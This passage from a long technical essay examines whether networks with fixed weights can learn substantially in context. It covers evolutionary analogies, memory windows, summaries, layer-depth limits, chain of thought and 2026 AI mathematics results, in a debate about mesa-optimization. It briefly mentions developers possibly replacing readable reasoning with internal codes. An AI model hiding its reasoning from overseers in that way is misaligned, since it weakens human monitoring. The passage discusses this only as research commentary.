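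Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a new search process, one that ran across many brains, lasted longer than any of them, and found fire, language and trade. To show how suddenly such discoveries could matter, he imagines a world where reciting a certain string of 128 bits casts a useful spell. The ancestors in that world could have had ample capacity to teach their children and still have gained nothing until someone found the string. One commenter objected that without symbolic language, none of the older channels of transmission could carry much general knowledge. Kulveit replied that this supported his point, because language is the kind of invention that can appear abruptly and make many others possible.

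Kulveit's reply weakens Pope's argument without restoring the original analogy. If nobody knows why human abilities leapt, Pope can't justify a denominator close to 1 in his ratio, nor can his opponents justify one close to 0. Kulveit is sceptical of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction.

### Long chains of thought

Pope wrote before models that reason at length became common. A commenter later argued that these models bring back the two-level structure Pope had said developers would avoid. Gradient descent is the outer process, and a chain of thought on a hard problem is an inner process that runs for a long time between weight updates.

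Another participant in the discussion pointed out two differences from evolution. First, training can adjust the weights in response to what the chain of thought contains, whereas natural selection depends only on how many descendants an animal left, not on what it saw or thought. Second, the model keeps what earlier training taught it from one chain of thought to the next, including its representation of human values. The participant expected the first difference to fade if developers replaced readable reasoning with internal codes that work better than language.

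The proportions are still far from the human ones. Even if we count every token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model writes as an update, Pope's 1.2 billion updates are 12,000 times as many as a chain of 100,000 tokens provides. Long chains of thought therefore restore the two levels of learning, but not the imbalance between them that his explanation depends on. A system that worked on one problem for months, with many copies sharing their results, would come closer to the human proportions.

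### How developers divide their computing

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers of many models used vastly more computation to train them than to run them. They thought this favoured leaving most of the optimization to outer training. The leading companies no longer fit this description well. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about equally between research and development, which includes training, and inference, or running finished models. Research and development had taken a larger share the year before. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

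Whether this counts against premise 4 again depends on whether we add up all the uses of a model or look at one. OpenAI has around a billion users. If they shared its inference equally, each would receive about a billionth of the computation used for research and development that year. An in-context learner in a single conversation therefore still uses very little computation compared with the process that produced it. Much of the inference also involves little or no learning, as when a model translates an email.

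In 2023, Pope doubted that OpenAI had used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used in the final training run, which would mean developers had no large store of discarded learning to tap. But Epoch AI has since found that final training runs account for only a small share of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spend on research computing. Much of the rest goes on experiments, and developers mostly discard the resulting networks once they have the results. This is more waste than Pope supposed, but the figures don't suggest anything near a billionfold gap.

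In-context learning resembles the animal case more closely, because most of what is learned is lost. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat window to see whether the model still knows it. Another critic of Pope describes a language model that works out a theorem and loses it when the context runs out. A mathematician, by contrast, can tell a colleague, who can use the result without repeating the work. By Pope's own account, human abilities leapt when people began to accumulate learning that used to be lost. How much AI systems could gain in the same way depends on how much of what they learn in use is worth keeping, and on whether developers find a good way to keep it, such as writing it into the weights.

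## How much experience a context can hold

Premise 1 includes the claim that learning in context is short-lived, which Marks accepted because contexts hold so little. But some tasks require a learner to remember only one step, while for others even thousands of steps are too few. What the learner does with old experience when it runs out of room also matters.

### The sliding window

In the experiments of Laskin and colleagues, each new step replaces the oldest one once the context is full, so the network acts only on its most recent experience. It retains what it has learned in context only while the context still contains some evidence for it.

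In Dark Room this does little harm. Suppose the window holds 40 steps, or two episodes. A learner that has found the goal can return to it in every later episode, adding new rewarded steps before the old ones drop out. The window's length matters only during the search. By the start of the fourth episode the first has dropped out, so the learner may search the same cells again.

Randomness makes the window much more costly. Imagine a building with 50 rooms, each with two doors. In every room one door opens on 60% of attempts and the other on 50%, and the agent has to find out which is which. Each attempt takes one step, and the window holds 4,000 steps. If the agent tries all 100 doors equally often, the window contains 40 attempts at each. The measured gap between the two doors of a room then has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

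$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts at each door. With $n = 40$ this is 0.11, slightly more than the true gap of 0.10. An agent that picks the door with the better record will be wrong about 18% of the time, or in nine of the 50 rooms.

After 40,000 steps, an agent that remembered everything would have 400 attempts at each door and would be wrong about 0.2% of the time. The agent with the window would still be wrong in about nine rooms after a million steps. It could easily do worse, because an agent that has settled on one door stops trying the other. Its records of the rejected door then drop out of the window, and it no longer has a reason to avoid that door.

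However, the agent needs only two numbers for each door to choose well, not 40,000 steps in memory: how many times it has tried the door and how many times the door opened. Those 200 numbers contain everything relevant, no matter how long the agent runs. A sliding window is wasteful here because it keeps full records of recent steps and nothing from earlier ones.

### Comparing the context with the training data

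Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, trained one network on 209 tasks, including controlling simulated robots, driving, and managing the heating of buildings. The network's context is a sliding window of up to 4,096 transitions (records of single steps). The training data contain 709.7 million transitions, about 173,000 times as many as the context can hold.

This ratio is too large for the network to repeat anything like its outer training in context. But it exaggerates the gap, because each context covers only one task. The average task has about 3.4 million training transitions, or 830 times what the context holds. Many of those are near-repeats, since the researchers produced them by adding different amounts of noise to the same demonstrator's actions.

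A few informative trials can be enough to learn a task, so the ratio doesn't show how much the network can learn in context. Polubarov and colleagues gave the network between 500 and 4,000 transitions of expert play on tasks it had not trained on. More transitions helped in three of the ten domains and made little difference in the other seven. In those seven, the first 500 seem to have given the network all it could use, so a longer context alone would not have helped. The network may need more experience when it learns from its own trials, which are usually less informative than expert play.

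A learner can also choose what to keep. *ICR-RL* (2025) compares several ways to continue learning once the context is full and finds that a simple method that removes duplicates works best. It concludes that the choice of transitions limits such a learner more than the size of its context does. But no single rule for choosing will suit every task. In the building with 50 rooms, repeated outcomes are the evidence, so removing duplicates would discard it.

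### Memory size and learning to learn

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, studied whether a network's ability to learn in context depends more on its number of weights or on the size of its memory. They trained networks to classify images using labelled examples in the context. To make thousands of tasks from one set of images, they scrambled the pixels differently for each task and shuffled the labels, so a network could do well on a new task only by learning from the examples.

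Kirsch and colleagues used "memory", or "state", to mean everything a network carries forward from earlier inputs. A recurrent network's state is a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every step. A transformer's state grows with the length of its context, its number of layers and the size of the vectors it stores. Kirsch and colleagues found that networks with similar state sizes learned about equally well, even when they had very different numbers of weights. After 99 examples of scrambled handwritten digits, their transformer classified the next one correctly 74% of the time, compared with 25% for an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

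At the time, context length seemed a serious obstacle because ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of inputs, which was still difficult for an in-context learner.

Later work confirms that memory size matters but also shows that networks often fail to use the memory they have. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, studied networks that compress the past into a fixed-size set of numbers. Each network read a list of paired symbols and later had to produce the second symbol of a pair when the first appeared again. It recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in its memory. Varying the number of weights from 270,000 to 4.4 million made little difference when memory size stayed the same. A single layer as large as those in the paper's language models recalled up to 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

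Yet ordinary training on text did not reliably teach such a network even to copy a passage from its context. In a sample of web text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair that had appeared earlier, so recall could improve few of the network's predictions during training. When Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context, recall improved without a larger memory.

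The number of weights may matter too. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measures how many associations a language model can hold at once before its recall collapses. Among models with up to 3 billion weights, capacity grows as the number of weights to the power of 0.82, so doubling the weights raises it by about 77%. But larger language models usually have more or wider layers, and therefore a larger state, so this doesn't clearly contradict Kirsch and colleagues' result. *On Memory* (2025) is harder to reconcile with theirs. It reports that quadrupling the state of one recurrent network, which helped to predict future images of a scene, did not improve recall.

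### Contexts of a million tokens

Contexts have grown a lot since 2022. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context of 1.05 million tokens for that model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for several models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and Google Cloud's *Long context* gives a million as the standard for Gemini.

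At nine tokens per step, GPT-6 Astra's input could hold all 100,000 steps that the single-actor A3C agent took on one Dark Key-to-Door task. For tasks like that, an in-context learner is no longer limited to using the last few episodes.

More realistic tasks fill the context much faster. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes an agent that answers difficult questions by searching for information. It used its tools about 30 times per question on average, and its context exceeded 120,000 tokens in the longest 5% of cases. At that rate, a million tokens would hold hundreds of searches.

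Even when the experience fits, the network may not use it well. Google Cloud reports that Gemini retrieves information from a million-token context with over 99% accuracy, but finding one passage is much easier than combining evidence from thousands of steps, as the agent with the 50 rooms has to do. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests something closer to this by having agents work out how an unfamiliar partner behaves. Contexts of up to 10,000 transitions helped somewhat in moderately difficult settings, but the agents still failed in the hardest ones. On one hard layout, the score of a network trained by algorithm distillation fell from −7.9 with 500 transitions to −8.8 with 2,000.

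Removing old material can even help. When the search agent in *LexiHorizon* dropped old search results from its context, its average number of tool calls rose from 29.5 to 54.9, and its rewards during training also rose. The paper suggests that the old results had been interfering with the agent's decisions. That is plausible, but the much shorter context could also have helped in other ways.

### Summaries in place of old experience

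A learner can compress old experience instead of dropping it. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer a buffer of 32 steps and a small summary. When the buffer fills up, the network writes a new summary from the old one and the buffer, then clears the buffer. The researchers trained the whole network on task reward without specifying what the summary should contain, so it learned to keep whatever helped it get more reward.

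They trained this network and several others on 500-step tasks, including a version of Dark Key-to-Door in an 8-by-8 room. They then fixed the weights and ran each network for 4,000 steps with the key and door in the same places. The table gives the number of doors opened per 500 steps.

| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors in a 500-step task | Doors in the last 500 of 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
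| Full history | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| Sliding window of 40 steps | 246.1 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| Buffer and summary | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 |
| Buffer only | 249.9 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 |

The network with the summary opened the most doors at the end, using about 1% of the memory that the full history took up. The full-history network was well behind, even though it had access to every step it had taken. Its context was by then far longer than any in its training, so its failure was probably due more to training than to storage.

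The sliding window did surprisingly well in the 500-step task. An agent that opens 24 doors in 500 steps opens one about every 21 steps, so a 40-step window usually contains a recent success, as in Dark Room. The sliding window did very badly in the longer run, but Wang and colleagues caution that this network also had to handle sequence positions it had not been trained on, so the loss of earlier evidence may explain only part of the drop.

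In another of their tasks, much like the one with the 50 rooms, the network watches 104 cards being dealt and has to report how many of a given category have appeared so far. When the relevant cards had already left the buffer, the network with the summary was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the one with the full history. The researchers could also calculate the counts from the summary with a simple linear formula, so the network had learned to keep a tally.

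This advantage has some theoretical support. For one class of prediction problems, *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can keep its errors low only if its context grows with the length of the task. A recurrent network can match its error rate with less storage. But a fixed-size memory limits recall, as *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) points out. This matters most when the learner can't tell in advance which details it will need.

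These results count against the claim that learning in context has to be short-lived. A network with fixed weights kept what it had learned for eight times as long as any task in its training, long after the original evidence was gone. But the task was easy to remember, since the positions of a key and a door in an 8-by-8 room amount to 12 bits, and a one-token summary worked about as well as a sixteen-token one. The network also improved mainly because it no longer had to search, which is very different from continuing to get better at something hard.

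### Facts and skills in an agent's notes

Agents built on language models do something similar in words. According to claudekit, an independent guide to Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 launched with a memory tool, the clearing of old tool results, and compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary. An agent that works for hours or days can fill its context several times and carry on by writing down what it still needs.

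It is less clear whether such notes preserve skills as well as facts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the summary seems to have held mostly facts. When they replaced an agent's summary with one from a different room, the agent tended to go first to where the key had been in that other room. When they changed the layout every 500 steps but let the agent keep its summary, it opened only 9.4 doors in each new layout, compared with 29.1 when it started with a blank summary. Practice in earlier layouts had not made it better at searching new ones, and its outdated memories apparently hindered it. However, the layout never changed within a training task, so training did not reward the network for storing general lessons about searching.

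Written notes can also contain procedures. If an agent has learned from a mistake to back up a database before changing it, a note to do so will improve its behaviour in the next session, but only because its weights already enable it to make backups. Other skills are much harder to write down. A chess player can't pass on ten years of practice in a page of advice, and adding more pages wouldn't help much.

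In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen writes that there is no universal recipe for keeping what a model learns in context after that context ends. Notes, retrieved documents and compressed contexts all help, but only a limited number fit in a model's context. For skills, he finds it more promising to train the model to behave without the context as it did with it. This training stores what the model learned in its weights, so it makes the whole system a better learner but doesn't show that a network with fixed weights could have managed alone.

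Researchers could find out what an experienced agent's notes contain by giving them to a fresh copy of the same model and testing the copy on problems the notes don't mention. If it did no better than a copy without notes, the notes would contain only facts about the old problems. If it did much better, the agent would have learned something more general and written it down.

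## How many learning steps fixed weights can carry out

Even if a learner's whole experience fits in its context, the network still has to work out what follows from it. The other half of premise 1 is that an in-context learner can do only what its fixed weights can compute. Byrnes thinks this limit matters much more than the limit on memory. He argued in March 2026 that learning is a long chain of steps, each building on the last, and that a network with fixed weights cannot complete all the steps however long its context is.

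### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes imagines DQN learning the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps, while a transformer trains to predict its moves. Developers then fix the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes says the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point where it played differently from DQN and better than DQN ever had in the training data, even if all ten million moves fit in the context.

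Byrnes's reason is that the example involves two learning algorithms. Gradient descent trains the transformer, while DQN's own rule changes the weights of the network that plays Breakout. Once the transformer's weights are fixed, it has to reproduce the effect of DQN's rule using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from the context. An ideal imitator with unlimited computation could search every possible program and would eventually arrive at DQN itself. Training can find only the transformer that comes closest, and Byrnes doubts that this is close enough to track millions of updates. He thinks the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run those steps and let the weights change.

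He makes an exception for short periods. He says future language models might reproduce what a sealed group of human geniuses could do in a minute, because people can hardly form new concepts in that time. He does not think the models could reproduce what the group could do in 100 years.

Complexity theory supports part of this. In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2018), Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang use a network's weights as computer memory, with +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value not yet computed. They choose training examples so that a few updates compute one logic gate from some of the weights and store the answer in another. Repeating these examples makes gradient descent carry out any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even in a network with one hidden layer. A general shortcut to the result of gradient descent would therefore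 also be a shortcut for all those computations, and hardly any computer scientists believe one exists.

However, the proof is about the exact path of the weights, on examples chosen to make that path complicated. In one construction, the weights gradually approach a single best solution, so it would be easy to predict roughly where they end up. An in-context learner doesn't have to follow another learner's path if it can reach an equally good result another way. For example, an agent choosing between the doors in the 50 rooms can replace thousands of small updates with one division per door.

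### The layer limit

In the discussion that followed, one participant restated the argument in terms of a transformer's layers. To produce one token, a transformer processes the context layer by layer in one forward pass. Each layer handles all positions in parallel, and information can reach a later position only by moving up a layer. A longer context therefore adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. On this argument, a transformer with $D$ layers can imitate at most about $D$ successive gradient steps in one pass, however long its context is.

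Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) describe the limit more formally in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A single pass through a transformer of fixed depth and precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit can solve without getting deeper or impractically wide as the input grows. The paper illustrates the limit with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on another, so extra people don't help.

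Their argument assumes that some problems computers can solve in a reasonable time cannot be split up in this way. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it. The results also concern worst cases, and Liu and colleagues point out that a parallel method may still solve most of the cases that come up in practice, or give good enough approximate answers. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) adds that it is still only a conjecture that applying functions one after another generally requires depth in proportion to their number. Gradient descent applies its updates one after another, so the general theory does not establish a strict limit of one step per layer.

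### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show how a single layer can carry out a step of learning. The context contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, followed by a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. Some unknown linear rule $y = Wx$ connects inputs to labels, and the network has to predict the missing label. An ordinary learner would start with a guess for $W$ and reduce the squared error

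$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2.$$

Let $r_i = y_i - W x_i$ be the error that the current guess makes on example $i$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the guess by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,x_i^{\top}.$$

If the first guess is $W = 0$, the prediction after one step is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{test}} = \Delta W\, x_{\text{test}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}}).$$

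After the gradient step, the prediction for a new input is a sum of the known labels, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, computes the same kind of sum. It compares a vector at one position with vectors at the others and uses the similarities to weight what it copies from them. With suitable parameters, the layer's output equals the prediction after the gradient step exactly. This requires linear attention, which omits the softmax that standard transformers use to turn similarities into positive weights adding up to 1.

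A second layer should take a second step, but the network has not stored $W$ anywhere. The construction gets around this by changing the labels instead. After the first step, the error is

$$L(W + \Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i) \rVert^2,$$

so subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each label has the same effect as adding $\Delta W$ to the weights. Each layer removes the part of the labels that it has explained and passes on the rest.

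Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and $\eta$ is 0.2. The rule is $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6.

| Layer | Labels it receives | Amount it adds | Prediction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

Every layer halves the remaining error, so ten layers would come within about 0.006 of the right answer.

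Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems without specifying a method, and its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that the best weights for such a layer carry out one step of gradient descent, slightly improved by scaling the step differently in different directions. For a network with $L$ layers, they found solutions that carry out $L$ steps.

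### How much one layer can do

Counting each layer as one gradient step underestimates what a transformer can do. The deeper networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained outperformed ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer, because they had also learned to transform the inputs in a way that speeds up learning. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) shows that one transformer layer can carry out a step of Newton's method, which usually needs far fewer steps than gradient descent.

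The number of layers still has to grow as problems get harder. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved this in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* for networks that must handle a range of regression problems. The range is described by a number $\kappa$, which is large if the inputs can vary much more in some directions than in others. The network needs at least about $\sqrt{\kappa}$ layers if each layer can take only a gradient-like step, and about $\log \kappa$ without that restriction. For $\kappa = 10{,}000$, ignoring constant factors, that means about 100 layers with the restriction and 9 without it. A network with too few layers will be badly wrong on some problem in the range, whatever its weights.

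Regression is unusually easy to learn and has a formula for the best answer, but there is no such formula for the neural network that DQN trains. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer with $2L$ layers can approximate $L$ gradient steps on a two-layer network. A transformer as deep as GPT-3, with 96 layers, could use this method to take 48 steps, about a twenty-thousandth of the million steps in Byrnes's example. Even those 48 might go wrong, because small early errors can lead to very different weights later. For a single pass, Byrnes's argument looks weak for simple regression and strong for training neural networks.

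### Whether language models learn this way

All of these results show what a transformer could do, or what small ones do after training on regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Revisiting the Hypothesis*, doubt that these findings explain language models, which train on ordinary text. For Meta's language model LLaMa to match the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the numbers in some of its weight matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

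Shen and colleagues also compared how LLaMa-7B learns from examples in its context with how it learns by gradient descent. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but the model's predictions changed when the researchers put the same eight examples in its context in ten different orders. The two kinds of learning also changed the probabilities of its answers in different ways. The researchers concluded that the equivalence between the two "remains an open hypothesis".

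A critique on the Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, points out that examples in a prompt can serve only to show the model what kind of answer to give. If a prompt gives the capitals of France, England and Spain and asks for Germany's, the model already has "Berlin" in its weights. In regression, the model has to work out the answer from the examples. The critique also notes that the match with gradient descent gets worse with softmax attention, which most language models use.

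In a follow-up, *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues found gradient-based learning inside small transformers trained to predict simple sequences. They suggest that something similar might underlie in-context learning in large language models, which is plausible but far from established. If large language models learn in context some other way, the number of gradient steps is the wrong measure for them. The layer limit would still apply, because it covers any method a single pass could use.

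### Writing the steps down

Another participant replied to Byrnes that a language model doesn't have to do all its learning in one pass. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer, so the next pass can continue from the result of the last. A model with 96 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can run through up to 960,000 layers in sequence.

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, proved that this makes a large difference even for a network with one layer. Their task is again regression, but the network has to output the unknown rule itself, a list of $d$ numbers called $w$. Without writing anything down first, the best such network takes a single gradient step. If the number of examples is only slightly larger than $d$, its total error grows as $d$ does. With written steps, the network puts its current estimate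 into the context, reads it along with the examples, and writes a better one:

$$w_i = w_{i-1} - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w_{i-1} \cdot x_j - y_j)\,x_j,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. About $\log d$ of these steps bring the error close to zero. Huang and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find suitable weights if the training data contain the worked steps, and that the trained network can go on for more steps than it saw in training. One fixed layer can therefore carry out many successive learning steps, so the layer limit doesn't apply to a learner that can write.

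The result extends well beyond regression. According to a 2026 survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ steps can simulate any logic circuit with $T$ gates. In practice, written steps seem to help where the theory predicts, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports gains only on benchmarks that are hard to solve in parallel. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which a 6-billion-weight model solved 20.6% of a set of school maths problems when it wrote out its working, and 5.2% when it had learned to answer directly.

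But simulating a circuit one gate at a time can be very slow. Each step Huang and colleagues allow contains the whole list $w$, while a language model has to write one token at a time. Suppose it imitated the training of a small network with a million weights, using one token per weight. Writing the weights once would nearly fill GPT-6 Astra's context, and a million updates would take a trillion tokens. Byrnes accepts that a language model could, in a trivial sense, do anything this way, since it could imitate a simple computer without understanding what the computer was doing. He thinks this is irrelevant in practice. A practical learner would need to write much less per step, such as a lesson in a sentence or two.

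### Activations that work like weights

The same participant argued that a lesson in the context can affect later passes in much the same way as a change to the weights. As a transformer reads, it stores some of each position's activations in the KV cache for later passes to use. If the model works out what a matrix is and writes a good explanation, the stored activations at the end of the explanation may contain a rich representation of the idea. Every later pass can then draw on it as it would on something in the weights.

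Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) shows how much such a store can hold. It replaced the ordinary KV cache for a long text with a much smaller one, trained by gradient descent on questions and answers about the text that the model generated. The small cache worked as well as the ordinary one and used 38.6 times less memory. Stored activations can therefore hold learned material, but in this case gradient descent put it there. It is less clear that a model could store such material just by reading and writing.

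Another participant described an obstacle. The early layers of a new pass can read only the early-layer activations of previous tokens, which contain little of what the model worked out in its later layers. The later layers' results can reach the early layers only through the tokens the model writes, and a token carries far less information than the activations that produced it. The participant who had proposed the idea agreed, but thought language models might manage anyway.

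### The linear algebra textbook

Byrnes answers with the thought experiment described earlier, in which a language model trained without any linear algebra gets textbooks on it in its context. One of his examples is a sentence explaining that a row operation on a matrix is the same as multiplying it by an elementary matrix. Almost every term in that sentence is new to the model, and the textbook defines each one using other new terms. The model has one forward pass to make enough sense of this to write a useful first token.

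When the model writes the second token, its weights are the same as before. Byrnes says it looks at the textbooks "with fresh eyes" and understands them no better than it did the first time. Anything it has written is only more text to read, like the textbooks themselves. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication, and he thinks no text could get a model through all of these steps in one pass.

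A human student with the same books and a notepad would succeed in a few weeks or months, because her brain would change as she read. The notes would matter much less, since she would still need weeks to learn the subject even if she had them on the first day. Byrnes expects that even the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing matrices would not help the model.

The participant who had defended written steps conceded that today's models would fail this test, but suggested that reinforcement learning might train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several, and notice when one hasn't worked. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning on this scale, since the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts that models learn in training. Another participant found Byrnes more convincing, and thought that fitting years of human learning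 into about ten successive steps of concept formation would be hopelessly inefficient.

The argument now depends more on what each pass can use than on the number of steps. The one-layer network of Huang and colleagues also starts afresh on each pass, but it makes progress every time because it learned in training what to do with an estimate of $w$. Language models similarly learn in training how to use definitions, and can use an invented word after reading what it means. Byrnes's prediction depends on this ability breaking down when dozens of new concepts build on one another. Researchers could test that more easily than by removing linear algebra from a training set. They could invent chains of two, five or twenty concepts, each defined using the one before, and see whether a model's answers get worse gradually or collapse once the chain gets too long. They would have to run the test with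 and without a chain of thought.

A comparison from July 2026 tested how well language models learn over a longer period by giving them a succession of new subjects and changed facts. Methods that altered only the prompt adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later ones. Compressing the context made the models more efficient but not much better at learning new tasks. Reinforcement learning that kept updating the weights worked best for changed facts, though noisy rewards could disrupt it. This fits Byrnes's view that some learning has to happen in the weights, but learning new facts and subjects is much less demanding than working out a new field. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that good methods for updating the weights may arrive sooner than people expect, which would make it less important how much models can learn with fixed weights.

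### The mathematics results of 2026

Byrnes believes that language models work well with concepts from their training data and badly with new ones. As evidence, he said in March 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that the models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. The models have since solved much harder problems.

In August, OpenAI's Astra model made ten advances in mathematics and converted every proof into a form a computer could check. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic said that the public Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt, no internet access and no human help. A public model normally runs with fixed weights, so Fable probably held everything it worked out in its context.

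The later results are more impressive, but there is less information about how the models reached them. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI updated the agents' weights during that time. In October, OpenAI released results from a model that had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). This suggests that the model relied on its context within each problem, although OpenAI could have changed the weights between problems. In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample in a five-page paper (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial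 intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, December 2026). It is also unclear whether that model's weights changed while it worked on the problem.

These models were not just recalling solutions, because none were known. But Byrnes never said that language models can't solve new problems. He thinks training covers so many concepts that a model can do a great deal by combining them. He says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could, without learning anything new, do programming tasks that take a skilled person a day. A five-page counterexample to an old question might well be a new combination of known concepts. Proof checkers also let agents try many ideas and discard the failures, so some of the success may come from search rather than learning.

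Still, this defence is harder to maintain for more difficult problems. Generations of mathematicians knew the same concepts and did not find these combinations. In June, Terence Tao still expected humans to keep the creative parts of mathematics while AI did most of the technical work, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Willison's *1st August 2026*. In the run that Alpöge described, humans had little to do beyond choosing the problems.

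Unless Byrnes can say in advance what would count as a new concept, any proof could be classed as a recombination of old ones. The records of the Navier–Stokes work could help test his claim. If the agents had fixed weights, introduced new ideas on the first day and built further ideas on them by the third, they did what he predicts such models cannot do. If they mainly tried a vast number of combinations of known techniques, his claim would not be refuted, but it would rule out much less than it seemed to in March.

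## How far the training tasks limit the learner

Premise 2 is that an in-context learner's training tasks and data limit what it can learn. This helps the optimistic argument only if the limit is tight. The first experiments with algorithm distillation were unlikely to reveal a looser limit, because nearly all their test tasks were close variants of the training tasks.

### Returning to the last reward

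This was the main point of Marks's 2022 critique. The 81 Dark Room tasks share the same room, moves and observations, and differ only in which cell gives a reward. Marks wrote that they count as different tasks only under a "pathologically narrow" notion of a task. Once the context contains a single reward, the learner has nothing left to find out. It can do well with a simple rule: if an earlier episode ended in a reward, return to the rewarded cell, and otherwise wander more or less at random.

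Marks strongly suspected that the distilled network had learned roughly this rule, with a few refinements, such as trying another part of the room after an episode without a reward. The network trained only on expert play had no failed episodes in its training data, and he guessed that it picked a goal from that data and kept walking there whether or not it received a reward.

A commenter was puzzled that the distilled network improved so quickly, since it had trained on poor early episodes as well as skilled ones. The commenter suggested that copying a successful episode might be such an easy rule that it distorts the imitation. If so, the network improved quickly partly because the tasks were easy, and not only because of how Laskin and colleagues recorded the histories.

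Marks's complaint fits some of the other DeepMind environments better than others, though he said it applied equally to all of them. Dark Key-to-Door needs only a slightly longer rule, which is to return to two places in the right order. In the bandit task, the network nearly matched UCB, which keeps a record for every arm, so the network probably did more than repeat its last success. But keeping a tally for each of ten arms falls far short of a general learning algorithm.

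*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) notes that researchers who trained agents to adapt to new tasks typically drew both the training and test tasks from a narrow range.

Marks proposed a test in which a network trained on Dark Room has to learn a task with keys and locked boxes. A learner that followed the simple rule of walking straight back to the last reward would fail, because it would arrive at the box without the key. Researchers have since tried similar tests on language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), for example, trains a model on games such as Minesweeper and tests it on others such as Mastermind.

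### A threshold in the number of training tasks

A network that does well on a new task may only have recognised which of its training tasks the new one resembles. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) distinguished recognition from learning by using linear regression, for which they could calculate exactly what a network would predict if it were doing one or the other.

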